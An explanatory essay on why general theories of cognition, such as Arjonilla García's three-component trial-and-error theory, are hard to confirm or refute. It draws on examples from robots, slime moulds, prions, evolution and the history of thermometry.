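# Why a general theory of cognition is hard to confirm or refute

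## What does a general theory of cognition claim, and what would it take to test one?

A general theory of cognition is meant to hold for every system that thinks or learns, whatever it is made of. Depending on the author, this includes humans, animals, single cells, computer programs, people working together with machines, and sometimes Darwinian evolution. Researchers in psychology, biology and computer science have proposed several such theories, but none has won general acceptance, partly because they are hard to check. *A three-component cognitive theory* (Arjonilla García, 2015) proposes a theory of this kind and names the difficulty of confirming or refuting it as the theory's biggest scientific drawback. In Arjonilla García's view, no cognitive system was open to scientific analysis "except maybe for the Darwinian cognition", meaning biological evolution, which he credits with cognitive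 abilities.

His theory is little known, and it comes from a master's thesis at Utrecht University that contains no experiments. It is still a good example because it is short, it makes the same kind of claim as better-known related theories, and its author identified its weak point himself.

A general theory of cognition is harder to test than an ordinary theory of human memory. People who hear a list of words tend to recall the first few better than the ones in the middle, and one explanation is that they silently rehearse the early words more. An experimenter can test this by having subjects count backwards between words, which interferes with rehearsal, and seeing whether the advantage of the early words disappears. Subjects are easy to find, and nobody disputes that they have memories. A theory about a single computer program is even easier to test, because its programmer can read the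 code.

A general theory has a different scope:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(C(x)\rightarrow P(x)\bigr)$$

A general theory of cognition claims that every cognitive system works by a given set of principles. A theory of human memory covers human beings, whom everybody can identify, but researchers disagree about what counts as a cognitive system. The general claim also covers organisms that nobody has examined and machines that nobody has built yet.

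### The three-component theory

Arjonilla García starts from trial and error. Someone who has a goal but no model for working out the right action in advance has to try things until one succeeds. He calls each attempt a *variant*. On his account, any system that works this way has three components. The *substrate* stores the variants and the mechanisms that turn them into effects, and it may be physical or immaterial. The *generator* produces new variants using heuristics, so it need not be blind. The *selector* keeps the variants that meet the goal and discards the rest.

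The components work in a cycle of four steps:

1. Generate: the generator produces one or more variants.
2. Express: the mechanisms of the substrate turn each variant into an effect.
3. Measure: the system compares the effect with the goal.
4. Select: the selector keeps what did well and drops the rest, and the next round of generation starts from the survivors.

Take a robot that has to throw a ball into a bucket four metres away and has no information about how balls fly. Its arm always releases the ball at 45 degrees, so the only thing it can vary is the speed. The substrate is the memory that holds a speed, plus the motors that turn the number into a throw. The generator picks speeds. The selector keeps whichever speed lands the ball closest to the bucket. Ignoring air resistance and the height of the arm, two cycles might go like this:

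| Cycle | Variant | Ball lands at | Miss | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 m/s | 0.9 m | 3.1 m | discards |
| 1 | 5.0 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.5 m | keeps |
| 1 | 8.0 m/s | 6.5 m | 2.5 m | discards |
| 2 | 4.4 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | discards |
| 2 | 5.6 m/s | 3.2 m | 0.8 m | discards |
| 2 | 6.3 m/s | 4.0 m | under 0.1 m | keeps |

The generator produces a wide range of speeds in the first cycle, then stays near 5 m/s in the second because that variant survived. A generator that drew speeds at random between 0 and 100 would probably get there too, but much later.

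An engineer who knew that the distance equals $v^2/g$, where $v$ is the speed and $g$ the acceleration of gravity, would have used this model to calculate the speed needed for 4 metres, $v=\sqrt{4\times 9.81}\approx 6.3$ metres per second, and thrown once. The theory's central claim is that trials are unavoidable without such a model.

The strength of that claim depends on what "model" means. If a model is anything that lets a system avoid trials, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it. Suppose a second robot copies the speed of 6.3 m/s from the first. It makes no trials and knows nothing about ballistics. A defender can reply that the copied number is itself a model, or that the first robot did the trials. Either reply saves the claim but makes it a bit emptier. Anyone who wants a testable version has to specify beforehand which kinds of stored information count as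 a model.

Arjonilla García also distinguishes between cognition and intelligence, terms most people use more or less interchangeably. He defines *cognition* as devising new methods and *intelligence* as running methods that already exist. Once the robot has settled on 6.3 m/s and keeps throwing at that speed, it is exercising intelligence in this sense. Any cognition happened in the two cycles before that.

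The reservation "if there was any" is a real one, because an engineer wrote the procedure that the robot followed: pick three speeds, keep the best, pick again nearby. The robot found a new way to hit a bucket if we describe its throws, but if we describe its search, it ran an existing method and devised nothing. The distinction between cognitive and intelligent does not by itself determine which description to use, and the choice matters because almost any learning program can count as cognitive under one description and merely intelligent under the other. Arjonilla García complained in 2015 that no learning algorithm outperformed its initial requirements, so he would presumably have called the robot intelligent rather than cognitive.

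He offers three families of systems as evidence, and each comes with an obstacle:

- **Biological evolution.** Here he has to set aside the traditional notion of evolution by chance and put in its place a reading of Darwinism on which evolution has cognitive abilities.
- **Human brains.** He proposes that attention does the selecting and that neural modules represent the variants, but by his own account brains were not open enough to analysis for anyone to check this.
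- **Artificial systems.** He found the methods of the day too limited to count as full examples, since no technology could solve challenges that its makers had not expected.

So the theory's support consists of three mappings, each stating which part of a real system plays which role in the theory. For evolution, the only candidate he thought could be analysed first requires a revised biology. For artificial systems, he was explaining why the examples fell short.

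The thesis ends with a design for a new cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms on which an artificial mind could run. This architecture would deal with its environment without any built-in model. Building it would be a partial test of the theory. If it worked, it would show that a substrate, a generator and a selector are enough to produce intelligent behaviour, but not that every cognitive system shares this design, as the theory claims. If it failed, the builders might just have chosen a poor generator.

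### Other general proposals

The best-known proposal of comparable ambition is narrower because it covers only humans. Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a single theory for the full range of human perception, thought and action. Newell (1992) wrote in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* that cognitive science had accumulated a massive number of solid regularities, along with many small theories, and urgently needed to integrate them. His exemplar was Soar, a cognitive architecture implemented as working software. He applied it to typing from a text, syllogisms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, taking instructions, and the stages children go through in learning how a balance beam tips. Because a unified theory in this sense covers many tasks but only one species, its proponents don't have to decide what counts as a cognitive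 system, and they test it on people.

Newell modelled all thinking as search in a *problem space*, a set of possible situations and the operations that lead from one to another. *Problem spaces language and connectionism issues for cognition* (1992), one of the published commentaries, doubts that this uniform description is as significant as he claimed. It suggests that the mind may instead consist of many distinct modules, only a few of which are properly problem spaces. Its complaint is that Newell's account leaves out too many details, not that his use of problem spaces is particularly wrong. That objection is harder to settle than a counterexample, because the author of a theory can always promise to supply the missing details. Newell offered his own theory, Soar, as one candidate and thought the field needed "multiple attempts" before it could settle on one theory.

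Comparisons in this tradition tend to judge theories on qualities other than truth. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) compares cognitive architectures with architectures from generative AI, and one of its criteria is completeness, meaning whether a theory includes all the parts needed to answer the questions it is meant to cover. Completeness matters for using a theory, but a complete theory can still be false. The paper found that generative architectures lacked, among other things, the ability to learn while in use. It also found that cognitive architectures could in principle be as complete as generative ones, but were not unless they included something like a generative component. An engineer can fill each of these gaps by adding a part, so neither camp has to give up its theory because of them.

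Hochberg's *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024) has a much wider scope than Newell's work. It covers all systems "from physics, to biology, humans and AI", and defines a system as an object that uses outside energy to lower entropy, roughly disorder, somewhere. Hochberg divides intelligence into two capacities. *Solving* is resolving uncertainty about the step at hand, and *planning* is breaking a complex goal into a sequence of smaller ones and weighing alternative routes. Some goals can be reached by solving alone but none by planning alone, so he infers that solving must have evolved first. He sets aside cognition as such and uses "intelligence" for achieving goals in general, so the term covers both sides of Arjonilla García's distinction.

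The ball-throwing robot also fits this theory, because each cycle resolves some uncertainty about the right speed. The two theories overlap more than they compete. Hochberg suggests that the paths a system takes towards a goal may also supply variations for later selection to act on, which makes them close to a variant generator. He gives equations for his measures and closes with predictions he regards as testable, but he grants that his approach "falls short of a readily testable, first principles framework" and offers it to stimulate discussion.

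The most recent of these proposals, *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), maps cognitive systems instead of proposing a law. It treats cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act upon information, and does not ask which systems have it. One map covers living things and constructs without neurons, another covers systems with neurons and the artificial agents comparable to them, and a third covers humans paired with AI. The axes of the first map are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. Bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown organoids and small robots made of living cells all have positions on it, but most of it is empty. The idea comes from biology, where researchers who could not agree on a definition of life have mapped its varieties instead.

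The empty regions are the interesting part, and also the part that is hard to test. Solé and colleagues attribute them to accidents of evolutionary history, to physical constraints and to the limits of what engineers can build. They add that an empty region on the first map does not mean that such a form of cognition is impossible. If somebody builds a system that belongs in an empty region next year, that fits. If the region stays empty for a century, that fits too. Besides, the positions are only relative to each other and the map has no scale of distance, so one cannot compute how far a new system ought to lie from an old one and then measure whether it does. None of this makes the maps useless, since they organise a mass of cases that otherwise have little to do with each other. It does mean that they are closer to a classification than to a theory that an observation could contradict.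 (Hochberg is one of the co-authors, incidentally, so the two proposals are not independent of each other.)

### What a test would have to do

Evidence *confirms* a theory when it makes the theory more credible than it was, which is weaker than proving it. How much more credible depends on how likely the evidence would have been if a rival theory were right. Write $T$ for the theory, $R$ for the rival and $E$ for the evidence. Then the rules of probability give

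$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}$$

The left side is the odds between the two theories after the evidence has come in, and the term on the far right is the odds before. The fraction in the middle determines how much the evidence changes the odds. If both theories lead us to expect the evidence, the fraction is close to one and the odds hardly change.

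The three mappings are weak evidence for the three-component theory because a thoughtful person would probably find them even if the theory were false. "Produces candidates" and "keeps some of them" are such loose descriptions that something in evolution will probably seem to fit each one. Suppose the chance of finding a mapping is 100 percent if the theory is true and 95 percent if it is false. One successful mapping then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and three independent ones multiply them by about 1.17. A single successful risky prediction, with a 90 percent chance of coming true under the theory and 10 percent under the rival, would multiply them by nine. These percentages are made up, but the large difference in strength between the two kinds of evidence does not depend much on the exact values.

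One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cognitive systems, whereas no number of favourable cases can prove it. But a counterexample can be hard to establish. If the theory says that every cognitive system has a selector, for example, a critic has to show both that a system is cognitive and that it has no selector anywhere in it. A defender can dispute either point, by arguing that the system only runs existing methods and so was never cognitive, or by looking again and finding a selector in a part that nobody had considered. Critics have made similar complaints about the free energy principle, a much more prominent proposal that living systems act to minimise surprise.

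These moves need not be dishonest. They follow from something that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out at the beginning of the twentieth century. A theory hardly ever yields a prediction alone. The physicist needs *auxiliary assumptions* as well, about the instruments, about outside disturbances, about which objects are present. In symbols, with $T$ for the theory, $A_1$ to $A_n$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ for the predicted observation:

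$$(T\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\rightarrow O$$

If $O$ fails to appear, at least one item in the bracket is false, but we can't deduce which one from that failure alone.

Two cases from astronomy show why it can take further observations to tell whether a prediction failed because the theory was wrong or because another assumption was. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, and Le Verrier again predicted an unknown planet, this one nearer to the Sun, but no such planet exists. Newton's theory was wrong in this case, and general relativity eventually accounted for the discrepancy.

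The most important auxiliary assumption for a general theory of cognition is the mapping. Suppose someone wants to test the three-component theory on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. In a maze containing food, this giant single cell forms a network of tubes that connects the food by short paths. A natural mapping makes the tubes the substrate, the spreading growth the generator, and the strengthening of well-used tubes the selector. But Solé and colleagues argue that the short path results from the cell's growth together with the experimenter's walls, which filter what the growth produces, rather than from computation inside the cell.

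On that account, part of the selection happens outside the mould. If a biologist blocked the strengthening of tubes and the mould still found the short path, she would have refuted the combination of the theory and her mapping of it onto the mould, but not necessarily the theory itself. A defender could respond by locating the selector in the walls, or by redefining the system as the mould plus the maze. He may even be right to do so, given what Solé and colleagues say about the walls. The experiment would count as a test of the theory if both sides agreed on the mapping beforehand.

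Running the theory as a computer program helps with some of this, because a program yields definite predictions. But the program must also specify many details that the theory leaves open. These are new auxiliary assumptions, and any of them may be the reason the output is wrong. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) calls this the problem of irrelevant specification. It argues that Newell's approach does not adequately deal with this problem or with the difficulties faced by the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. It does not claim that these difficulties rule out unified theories.

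*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AUTOCOG, a system that runs behavioural experiments and revises psychological theories in light of the results. It keeps each theory in two forms: a description in ordinary language, and an executable model that generates simulated participants to compare with the observed ones. An arbitration step follows the comparison. If it calls for a revised model, AUTOCOG keeps the description and regenerates only the executable components. If it calls for a revised theory, AUTOCOG replaces both. The arbitration step has to answer Duhem's question in every such cycle, because a mismatch in the data does not show whether the theory or the model is at fault. In some runs, the developers replaced the participants with a known cognitive model to check whether AUTOCOG recovered it. Nobody can make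 that check for evolution or the brain, because the correct model isn't known.

The last concept is *underdetermination*: the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories. If the earlier robot does its trials behind a screen and throws in public only the winner of each cycle, a spectator sees two throws, landing at 2.5 and 4.0 metres. A second robot has no set of variants to choose from. It throws at 5 m/s, measures how far the ball fell short, and raises its speed by 0.9 m/s for every missing metre. Its first throw falls short by 1.45 metres before rounding, so its second speed is $5+0.9\times1.45\approx 6.3$ m/s. Both robots produce the same two throws, so the spectator cannot tell from the throws alone which robot selects among variants and which corrects its error.

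This sort of underdetermination can be temporary. If the bucket is moved to six metres and both robots start afresh, the correcting robot again opens with 5 m/s, and its throw lands at 2.5 metres. The selecting robot tries 3, 5 and 8 m/s behind its screen, finds that 8 comes closest, and lands its first public throw at 6.5 metres. This one extra experiment separates the robots, but only because each robot's rule specifies numbers. The statement that a system has some generator and some selector doesn't determine which speed comes next. Someone who claimed only this could accept either throw, and could even redescribe the correcting robot as a generator that makes one variant at a time.

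## Who decides what counts as a cognitive system?

To test the claim that every cognitive system has a selector, a researcher has to look for selectors in a sample of cognitive systems. To choose the sample, she needs a way to tell which systems are cognitive. She could use a theory of cognition for this, but she is trying to test such a theory.

In the general claim $\forall x\,(C(x)\rightarrow P(x))$, $C(x)$ means that $x$ is a cognitive system and $P(x)$ means that it works by the principles of the theory. If a theorist defines cognitive systems as the ones that work by those principles, $C$ and $P$ are the same and the claim becomes

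$$\forall x\,\bigl(P(x)\rightarrow P(x)\bigr)$$

If a theorist defines a cognitive system as anything with the components the theory requires, the theory amounts to the claim that anything with those components has them. That is true of everything, including rocks, and no experiment can contradict it. Few theorists do this openly, but they can easily do so by accident if they settle each doubtful case by checking whether it has the right components.

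One of the two ball-throwing robots tries several speeds and keeps the best, while the other measures its miss and corrects the next throw. Whether the correcting robot counts against the three-component theory depends on how a cognitive system is defined. If it is anything that finds its way to a goal in an unfamiliar situation, both robots qualify, and the correcting robot looks like a counterexample because it never chooses among variants. A definition that requires trying out alternatives excludes the correcting robot, so it is no longer a counterexample.

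A theorist can therefore exclude counterexamples by defining cognition narrowly, or add confirming cases by defining it broadly. A broad definition isn't suspicious in itself, because each system it adds could also be a counterexample. But either kind of definition biases the test if the theorist chooses it after seeing which systems fit the theory. Suppose she examines 50 systems and finds the predicted selector in 35 of them. If she then decides that the other 15 were never cognitive, she can report that all 35 cognitive systems she examined have a selector.

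Something similar happens with a much older universal claim, the empiricist doctrine that all knowledge ultimately rests on sense experience. Miłkowski (2017), in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?*, looks for a counterexample among early animals. On one hypothesis, nervous systems first evolved to coordinate muscles and only later to respond to stimuli. Its supporters have simulated a tube-shaped animal as a lattice of excitable cells wrapped around a cylinder. The lattice produces coordinated patterns of activity without sensory input. If such an animal is cognitive, cognition does not require senses.

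But some theorists define minimal cognition as the coordination of sensing with movement. On their definition, the tube isn't cognitive, so it isn't a counterexample to empiricism. Miłkowski rejects this definition because he denies that cognition needs sensory information, which is the point in dispute. He chooses another that requires only a self-preserving internal organisation resembling neural activity. He is open about the choice, and he claims only that empiricism could in principle turn out false. Still, an empiricist who prefers the sensorimotor definition has no reason to concede.

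### The slime mould as a test case

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, the maze-solving cell from the earlier discussion of mappings, is a good test for definitions of cognition because biologists know a lot about how it works but still disagree about whether it is cognitive. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes a single cell, with millions of nuclei but no neurons, that can cover 900 square centimetres and crawl at up to five centimetres an hour. Small regions of the cell contract rhythmically, and each region pulls its neighbours into its rhythm. Food makes a region contract faster and soften, so the contents of the cell flow towards it, while light and certain salts make it stiffen. Tubes thicken if they lie along the flow and wither if they lie across it.

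This is enough for some impressive results. Researchers placed food on a plate at the positions of railway stations around Tokyo, and in about 26 hours the mould pruned itself to a network comparably efficient to the real one. But none of this is learning. Reid points out that nobody has framed the maze experiments as tests of learning, since no mould gets the same maze twice. In one of the mazes, the scent of the food spread along the channels, and the mould only had to follow it.

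Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour published the best-known learning experiment in 2016. Their slime moulds had to cross a bridge of agar gel to reach food. One group's bridge contained quinine and another's contained caffeine, bitter substances that slime moulds avoid but that did no harm here. A control group had a plain bridge. The moulds with bitter bridges crossed slowly at first but got faster with repetition, and after six days they behaved like the control group. After two days without the bitter substance, their reluctance came back. Moulds that had got used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa.

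Psychologists call this *habituation*, a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. The two additional results rule out simpler explanations. A mould that had worn out or permanently lost its sensitivity wouldn't have recovered after two days, and general fatigue would have affected its response to both substances.

Whether this result bears on the three-component theory depends on how cognition is defined. A simple mechanism can produce habituation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bitter bridge delays an untrained mould by four hours and every daily crossing halves the delay, so that by the sixth day it is seven and a half minutes. One stored quantity that shrinks with exposure and grows back with rest would produce this, without a set of variants or anything that selects among them. The real mechanism may well be more complicated. If learning is enough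 to make a system cognitive, the mould is a potential counterexample. But if cognition means devising new methods, as it does for Arjonilla García, the experiment has no bearing on his theory, because a mould that merely stops hesitating hasn't shown any new method.

### Where to draw the line

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) use the name *cognition thesis* for the view that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if they are arranged appropriately. A general theory of cognition assumes this thesis and also describes the arrangement. The thesis could be true even if no general theory is, since brains and moulds might produce cognition in different ways. Finding out whether they do would require comparing the systems that have cognition, and researchers identify these in at least four ways.

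The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that a cognitive process must involve representations, which are states that are about something, and that these states must have their meaning in their own right. A thought about milk meets this requirement because it doesn't need a reader, unlike a shopping list, which is about milk only because people read it that way. Adams and Aizawa proposed the requirement in a dispute over whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. One argument for it is that cognitive science otherwise has trouble saying what its subject is. A stomach also takes things in, processes them and responds differently to different inputs, but digestion isn't something psychologists want to study as cognition.

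*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) reports that Adams applies a strict version to microbes, requiring representations that are sensitive to how they present a thing. For example, somebody can believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is H₂O in it. By this standard, he considers it preposterous to look for cognition in bacteria, and harmful to both cognitive science and biology. The slime mould doesn't qualify either, at least on the evidence of the bridge experiments, which show that its response to quinine changes but not that it represents quinine as anything. It does mostly avoid the slime trails it has left behind, which gives it a sort of external memory, somewhat like the notebook.

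A general theory restricted to systems with representations would have far fewer possible counterexamples. Those that remained would also be harder to confirm, because philosophers disagree about which inner states have meaning of their own. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare the search for a defining mark of cognition to fighting the hydra, since every proposed criterion has led to demands for further criteria.

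Pamela Lyon, Michael Levin and other researchers in a programme called *basal cognition* start from organisms instead of a definition. They treat cognition as a toolkit of capacities, including memory, learning, decision-making, perception and anticipation, and look for these capacities and their mechanisms in simple organisms. They argue that human abilities must have evolved from earlier ones, and that a definition modelled on human beings would hide these predecessors.

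A precedent from developmental biology makes this more persuasive. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, wrote that looking for homologous genes, which different species inherit from a common ancestor, was "quite futile" except in very close relatives. Then, in the 1980s, biologists found that the *Hox* genes, which help to lay out a fruit fly's body from front to back, exist across many groups of animals. Anyone who had limited the search in advance on theoretical grounds would have missed them. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, the field that grew out of such findings flourished without a satisfactory definition of "development".

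The precedent only partly applies. Biologists can compare DNA sequences without agreeing on what development is, but comparing learning in a mould with learning in a rat takes more interpretation. Sceptics reply that there is no irrefutable evidence that the two are even remotely similar. The toolkit is also not quite neutral, because its compilers based it on capacities that researchers had already observed in bacteria, which guaranteed that bacteria would qualify.

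Common ancestry also makes it harder to use these organisms as evidence for a general theory. If a thousand species share a mechanism because one ancestor had it, they are closer to one confirming case than to a thousand. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims want researchers to separate inherited similarities from ones that evolved independently, for the sake of good evolutionary biology. The distinction also matters for testing a general theory, because similarities that evolved independently are much stronger evidence.

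Daniel Dennett held that a system is a believer if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals and expecting it to act rationally on them. He thought no further inner fact was needed. He had a good argument from chess computers. A player can often anticipate the computer's move by asking what a strong opponent would do next, but she could never work it out from the voltages in its circuits. So a player who takes the stance is tracking a real pattern in the machine's behaviour.

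This answer would make a general theory of cognition unusually testable. It identifies cognitive systems by their behaviour, so a claim about what is inside them can turn out to be false. For example, a machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table would count as cognitive if it behaved well enough, even though it would have no generator. The general theory would probably be false, because there is no obvious reason why everything worth treating as an agent should share the same parts. The slime mould is a borderline case. Someone taking the stance would predict that it will head for food and avoid bitter bridges, but so would someone using an account of how it softens and stiffens. How much the stance adds depends on what else the person making the prediction knows, so two careful researchers could end up with different lists of cognitive systems.

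Gershenson, in *On the Notion of Cognition*, also thinks that cognition is something observers describe in a system rather than a part of it, but he concludes that there is no single proper theory of it. A bee is cognitive in the context of navigation but not in that of chess. Any system that acts successfully can count as knowing what to do, so a tree knows when spring has come and a rock knows how to fall, as long as someone can find a context where this makes sense. In that broadest sense, the three-component theory is false, because a falling rock doesn't try variants. A defender would have to name the contexts the theory is about, and so would again have to decide which systems count as cognitive.

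Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on animal minds, has also argued that researchers shouldn't have to wait for a definition of cognition before studying it. Miłkowski mentions the possibility that there is no overarching notion of cognition and no need for one, and draws a comparison with biology, which has no single notion of life and isn't harmed by the lack. Different disciplines can use different notions as long as they can identify the phenomena they care about and don't duplicate each other's work or talk past each other.

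That seems right for running experiments, but it suits someone with a general theory less well, because they need a single subject for the theory to cover. Biology does have very general theories, but they don't depend on the word "life". Natural selection applies to anything, alive or not, that varies, passes on its variations and leaves more or fewer copies as a result. Arjonilla García could similarly avoid depending on the word "cognition" by claiming that every system reaching a goal for which it has no model does so by trials. Nobody would then have to decide whether slime moulds think. But he would have to say what a model is, and he could call the result a theory of all cognition only if he argued that all cognitive systems fit this description.

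### Evolution and prions

In a later paper, *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019) blame deeply rooted, human-centred assumptions about intelligence for the lack of a theory that covers humans, machines and anything else that behaves intelligently. They think these assumptions exclude biological evolution before anyone has examined it properly. They admit that accepting their argument requires a prior bias towards its conclusion.

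This admission is unusually frank, and it limits what the argument can show. The argument contains no observation that would be more likely if Arjonilla and Kobayashi were right, so someone who starts at a hundred to one against evolution being cognitive should stay at about those odds. The charge has some force against people who derive their definition from human thinkers and then conclude that only human-like things satisfy it, but a definition widened in order to include evolution has the same defect.

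The 2015 thesis also discusses prions, a smaller case that is easier to work through because laboratory results bear on it. A *prion* is a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too, which is how diseases such as scrapie in sheep spread through the brain. Prions multiply, and if they also evolved, they would count as cognitive on Arjonilla García's view. He argued that they do not evolve, because their amino-acid sequence, the chain of building blocks that makes up the protein, does not vary.

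*Darwinian Evolution of Prions in Cell Culture* (Li, Browning and colleagues, 2009) reports that cloned prion populations gradually became mixed as "mutants" accumulated, probably differing in how the protein folds. When the researchers moved prions from brain to cultured cells, prions suited to cells outcompeted those suited to brain, and the opposite happened when they moved them back. The drug swainsonine favoured a resistant strain, but susceptible prions did better without it. *Mutation and Selection of Prions* (2012) adds that prions of the 22L strain that had lost the ability to infect one cell line while growing in another became indistinguishable from the original strain again in mouse brain.

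Arjonilla García could accept prions as cognitive systems, with the protein as the substrate, its shapes as the variants, folding errors as the generator, and the surroundings as the selector. Prions would then confirm his theory, but only weakly, because they could not have counted against it. If they had shown no variation, they would have fallen outside the theory's scope.

He could also exclude prions by requiring the generator to use heuristics, as his account of generators suggests, and calling misfolding a mere accident. But most biologists think of genetic mutation as accidental too. If accidents don't qualify, ordinary Darwinian evolution may be excluded along with prions, and the theory depends even more heavily on his revised reading of biology.

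Another reply is that prions don't generate anything. The resistant shapes may have been there all along in small numbers, and the drug only made them more common. Experiments can bear on this reply. *Types and Strains*, a review of protein aggregation in brain diseases, notes that Li and colleagues left open whether resistant variants existed before the drug or arose during exposure to it, and *Prion and Prion-Like Protein Strains* (2019) sets out a similar pair of hypotheses for how new strains appear in general. But Oelschlegel and Weissmann (2013), in *Acquisition of Drug Resistance and Dependence by Prions*, point out that even cloned populations became diverse, which indicates that something like mutation happens in the folding. So new shapes seem to arise, whether or not the drug plays a part. The supply has limits, since the standard procedure gave them no resistant variants with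 another strain, RML.

The last option is to redraw the system's boundaries. The infected cell supplies the fresh protein, and the cell and the drug determine which shapes prevail, so one could say that the prion has no selector of its own and that the candidate is the prion plus the cell. A defender did the same when he counted the walls of the maze as part of the slime mould's selector. But the environment also does much of the selecting in biological evolution, so anyone who accepts a selector outside the organisms there needs a reason to reject one outside the prion.

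The most honest of these replies is probably to admit the factual mistake and count prions as cognitive, because that leaves the definition unchanged. Many readers will think a definition that makes proteins cognitive is too broad. Gershenson wouldn't, since he already allows that a protein may know how to take up a phosphate group. No experiment on prions would settle this disagreement.

### How thermometry got out of a similar circle

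In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how physicists dealt with circularity of this kind. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced degrees is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this requires another thermometer, which raises the same question.

Experimenters began with bodily sensation, which let them distinguish hot from cold but not much more. Early instruments without a numbered scale agreed with sensation well enough for people to trust them, and then turned out to be more consistent. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, while the instrument shows the same level both times. With these instruments, experimenters could look for *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice. Boiling water was less steady than they had hoped,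 because its temperature varied with the air pressure and the vessel. They solved this by specifying the pressure and measuring the steam instead of the water.

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree between them. If thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are marked at freezing and boiling, and each scale is divided into a hundred equal parts, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26 when the mercury reads 50. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by requiring that those of the same type give the same readings. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass diverged at high temperatures, and air thermometers did better. Matching readings don't prove that a type of thermometer is accurate, but when two thermometers of the same type give different readings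 at the same temperature, at least one must be wrong.

Some early temperature scales, including Newton's and Fahrenheit's, used the heat of the human body as a fixed point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly uses people as a reference for measuring how close AI systems are to general intelligence. It lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's score on a faculty depends on the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

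Burnell and colleagues say their framework is not a definitive account of cognition, and they expect to find that machines have cognitive processes that people lack. A human standard makes sense for comparing machines with people, but it is less useful for a general theory. A slime mould can't do the tasks, and the framework deliberately measures what a system accomplishes, not how, so a complete profile would not show whether the system contains a selector. The history of thermometers suggests that starting from human beings need not prevent a general theory, despite Arjonilla and Kobayashi's fears, provided that researchers later replace the human standard with a steadier one.

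Psychologists have done something like Regnault's check for single capacities. Voudouris and colleagues describe a case in which dogs did badly at finding a reward that an experimenter had moved out of sight inside a container. Early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, but the container had distracted the dogs, and several independent measures now suggest that they do have the ability. In the 1900s, people made the opposite error with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from his owner. Researchers didn't need a definition of cognition to correct either mistake.

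Habituation is perhaps the closest thing to a fixed reference point for comparing cognitive systems. Researchers look for the same signs in people, sea slugs and slime moulds: the response declines, recovers after a rest, and stays strong for a different stimulus. But these signs only identify habituation, not cognition in general. Temperature is easier to compare because it is a single quantity, and any two bodies left in contact will reach the same temperature, so a physicist can compare a stone with a bath of water. No equivalent test can show whether a dog is more cognitive than a slime mould, and with ten or more faculties to consider, there may be no single ranking to discover.

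Testing a theory of cognition only on undisputed cases, such as humans, apes, crows and rats, can't show whether it is general. These animals all have brains and share an ancestor that had neurons, so they leave open whether the theory holds for systems without neurons. Physicists had a comparable problem measuring temperatures below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. They used other thermometers there, after checking them against mercury thermometers at temperatures where both worked. Similarly, habituation can be tested in both animals and slime moulds, but it is hard to think of a test that would apply to both a dog and Darwinian evolution.

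## Can Darwinian evolution serve as the test case?

Evolution may be hard to compare with a dog, but biologists can examine it much more closely than they can a dog's thoughts. They can read an organism's genome, count its offspring and, with bacteria, follow several generations in a day. Arjonilla García thought evolution might be the only cognitive system open to analysis.

In his mapping, mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes from two parents) are the generator, natural selection is the selector, DNA and RNA are the substrate, and each generation is one cycle. The mapping needs some repair before anybody tests it. His substrate includes the mechanisms that turn variants into effects, and DNA has no effects on its own, so the substrate must also include the cell and the growing body. The "measure" step is harder to map. The ball-throwing robot compares each throw with the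 bucket's position, but nothing compares a moth with a goal. Birds find fewer of the dark moths on sooty bark, and this has to count as both measuring and selecting.

### A fit that was never in doubt

Even with these repairs, the fit is weak evidence for the theory. Biologists have explained adaptation by variation and selection since Darwin, so a theory that requires a generator and a selector was bound to fit evolution. It would fit just as well if brains worked on some other principle, so the fit doesn't make the theory more likely to be true of brains. Arjonilla García seems to recognize part of the problem, since he grants that accepting evolution as cognitive is partly a matter of faith.

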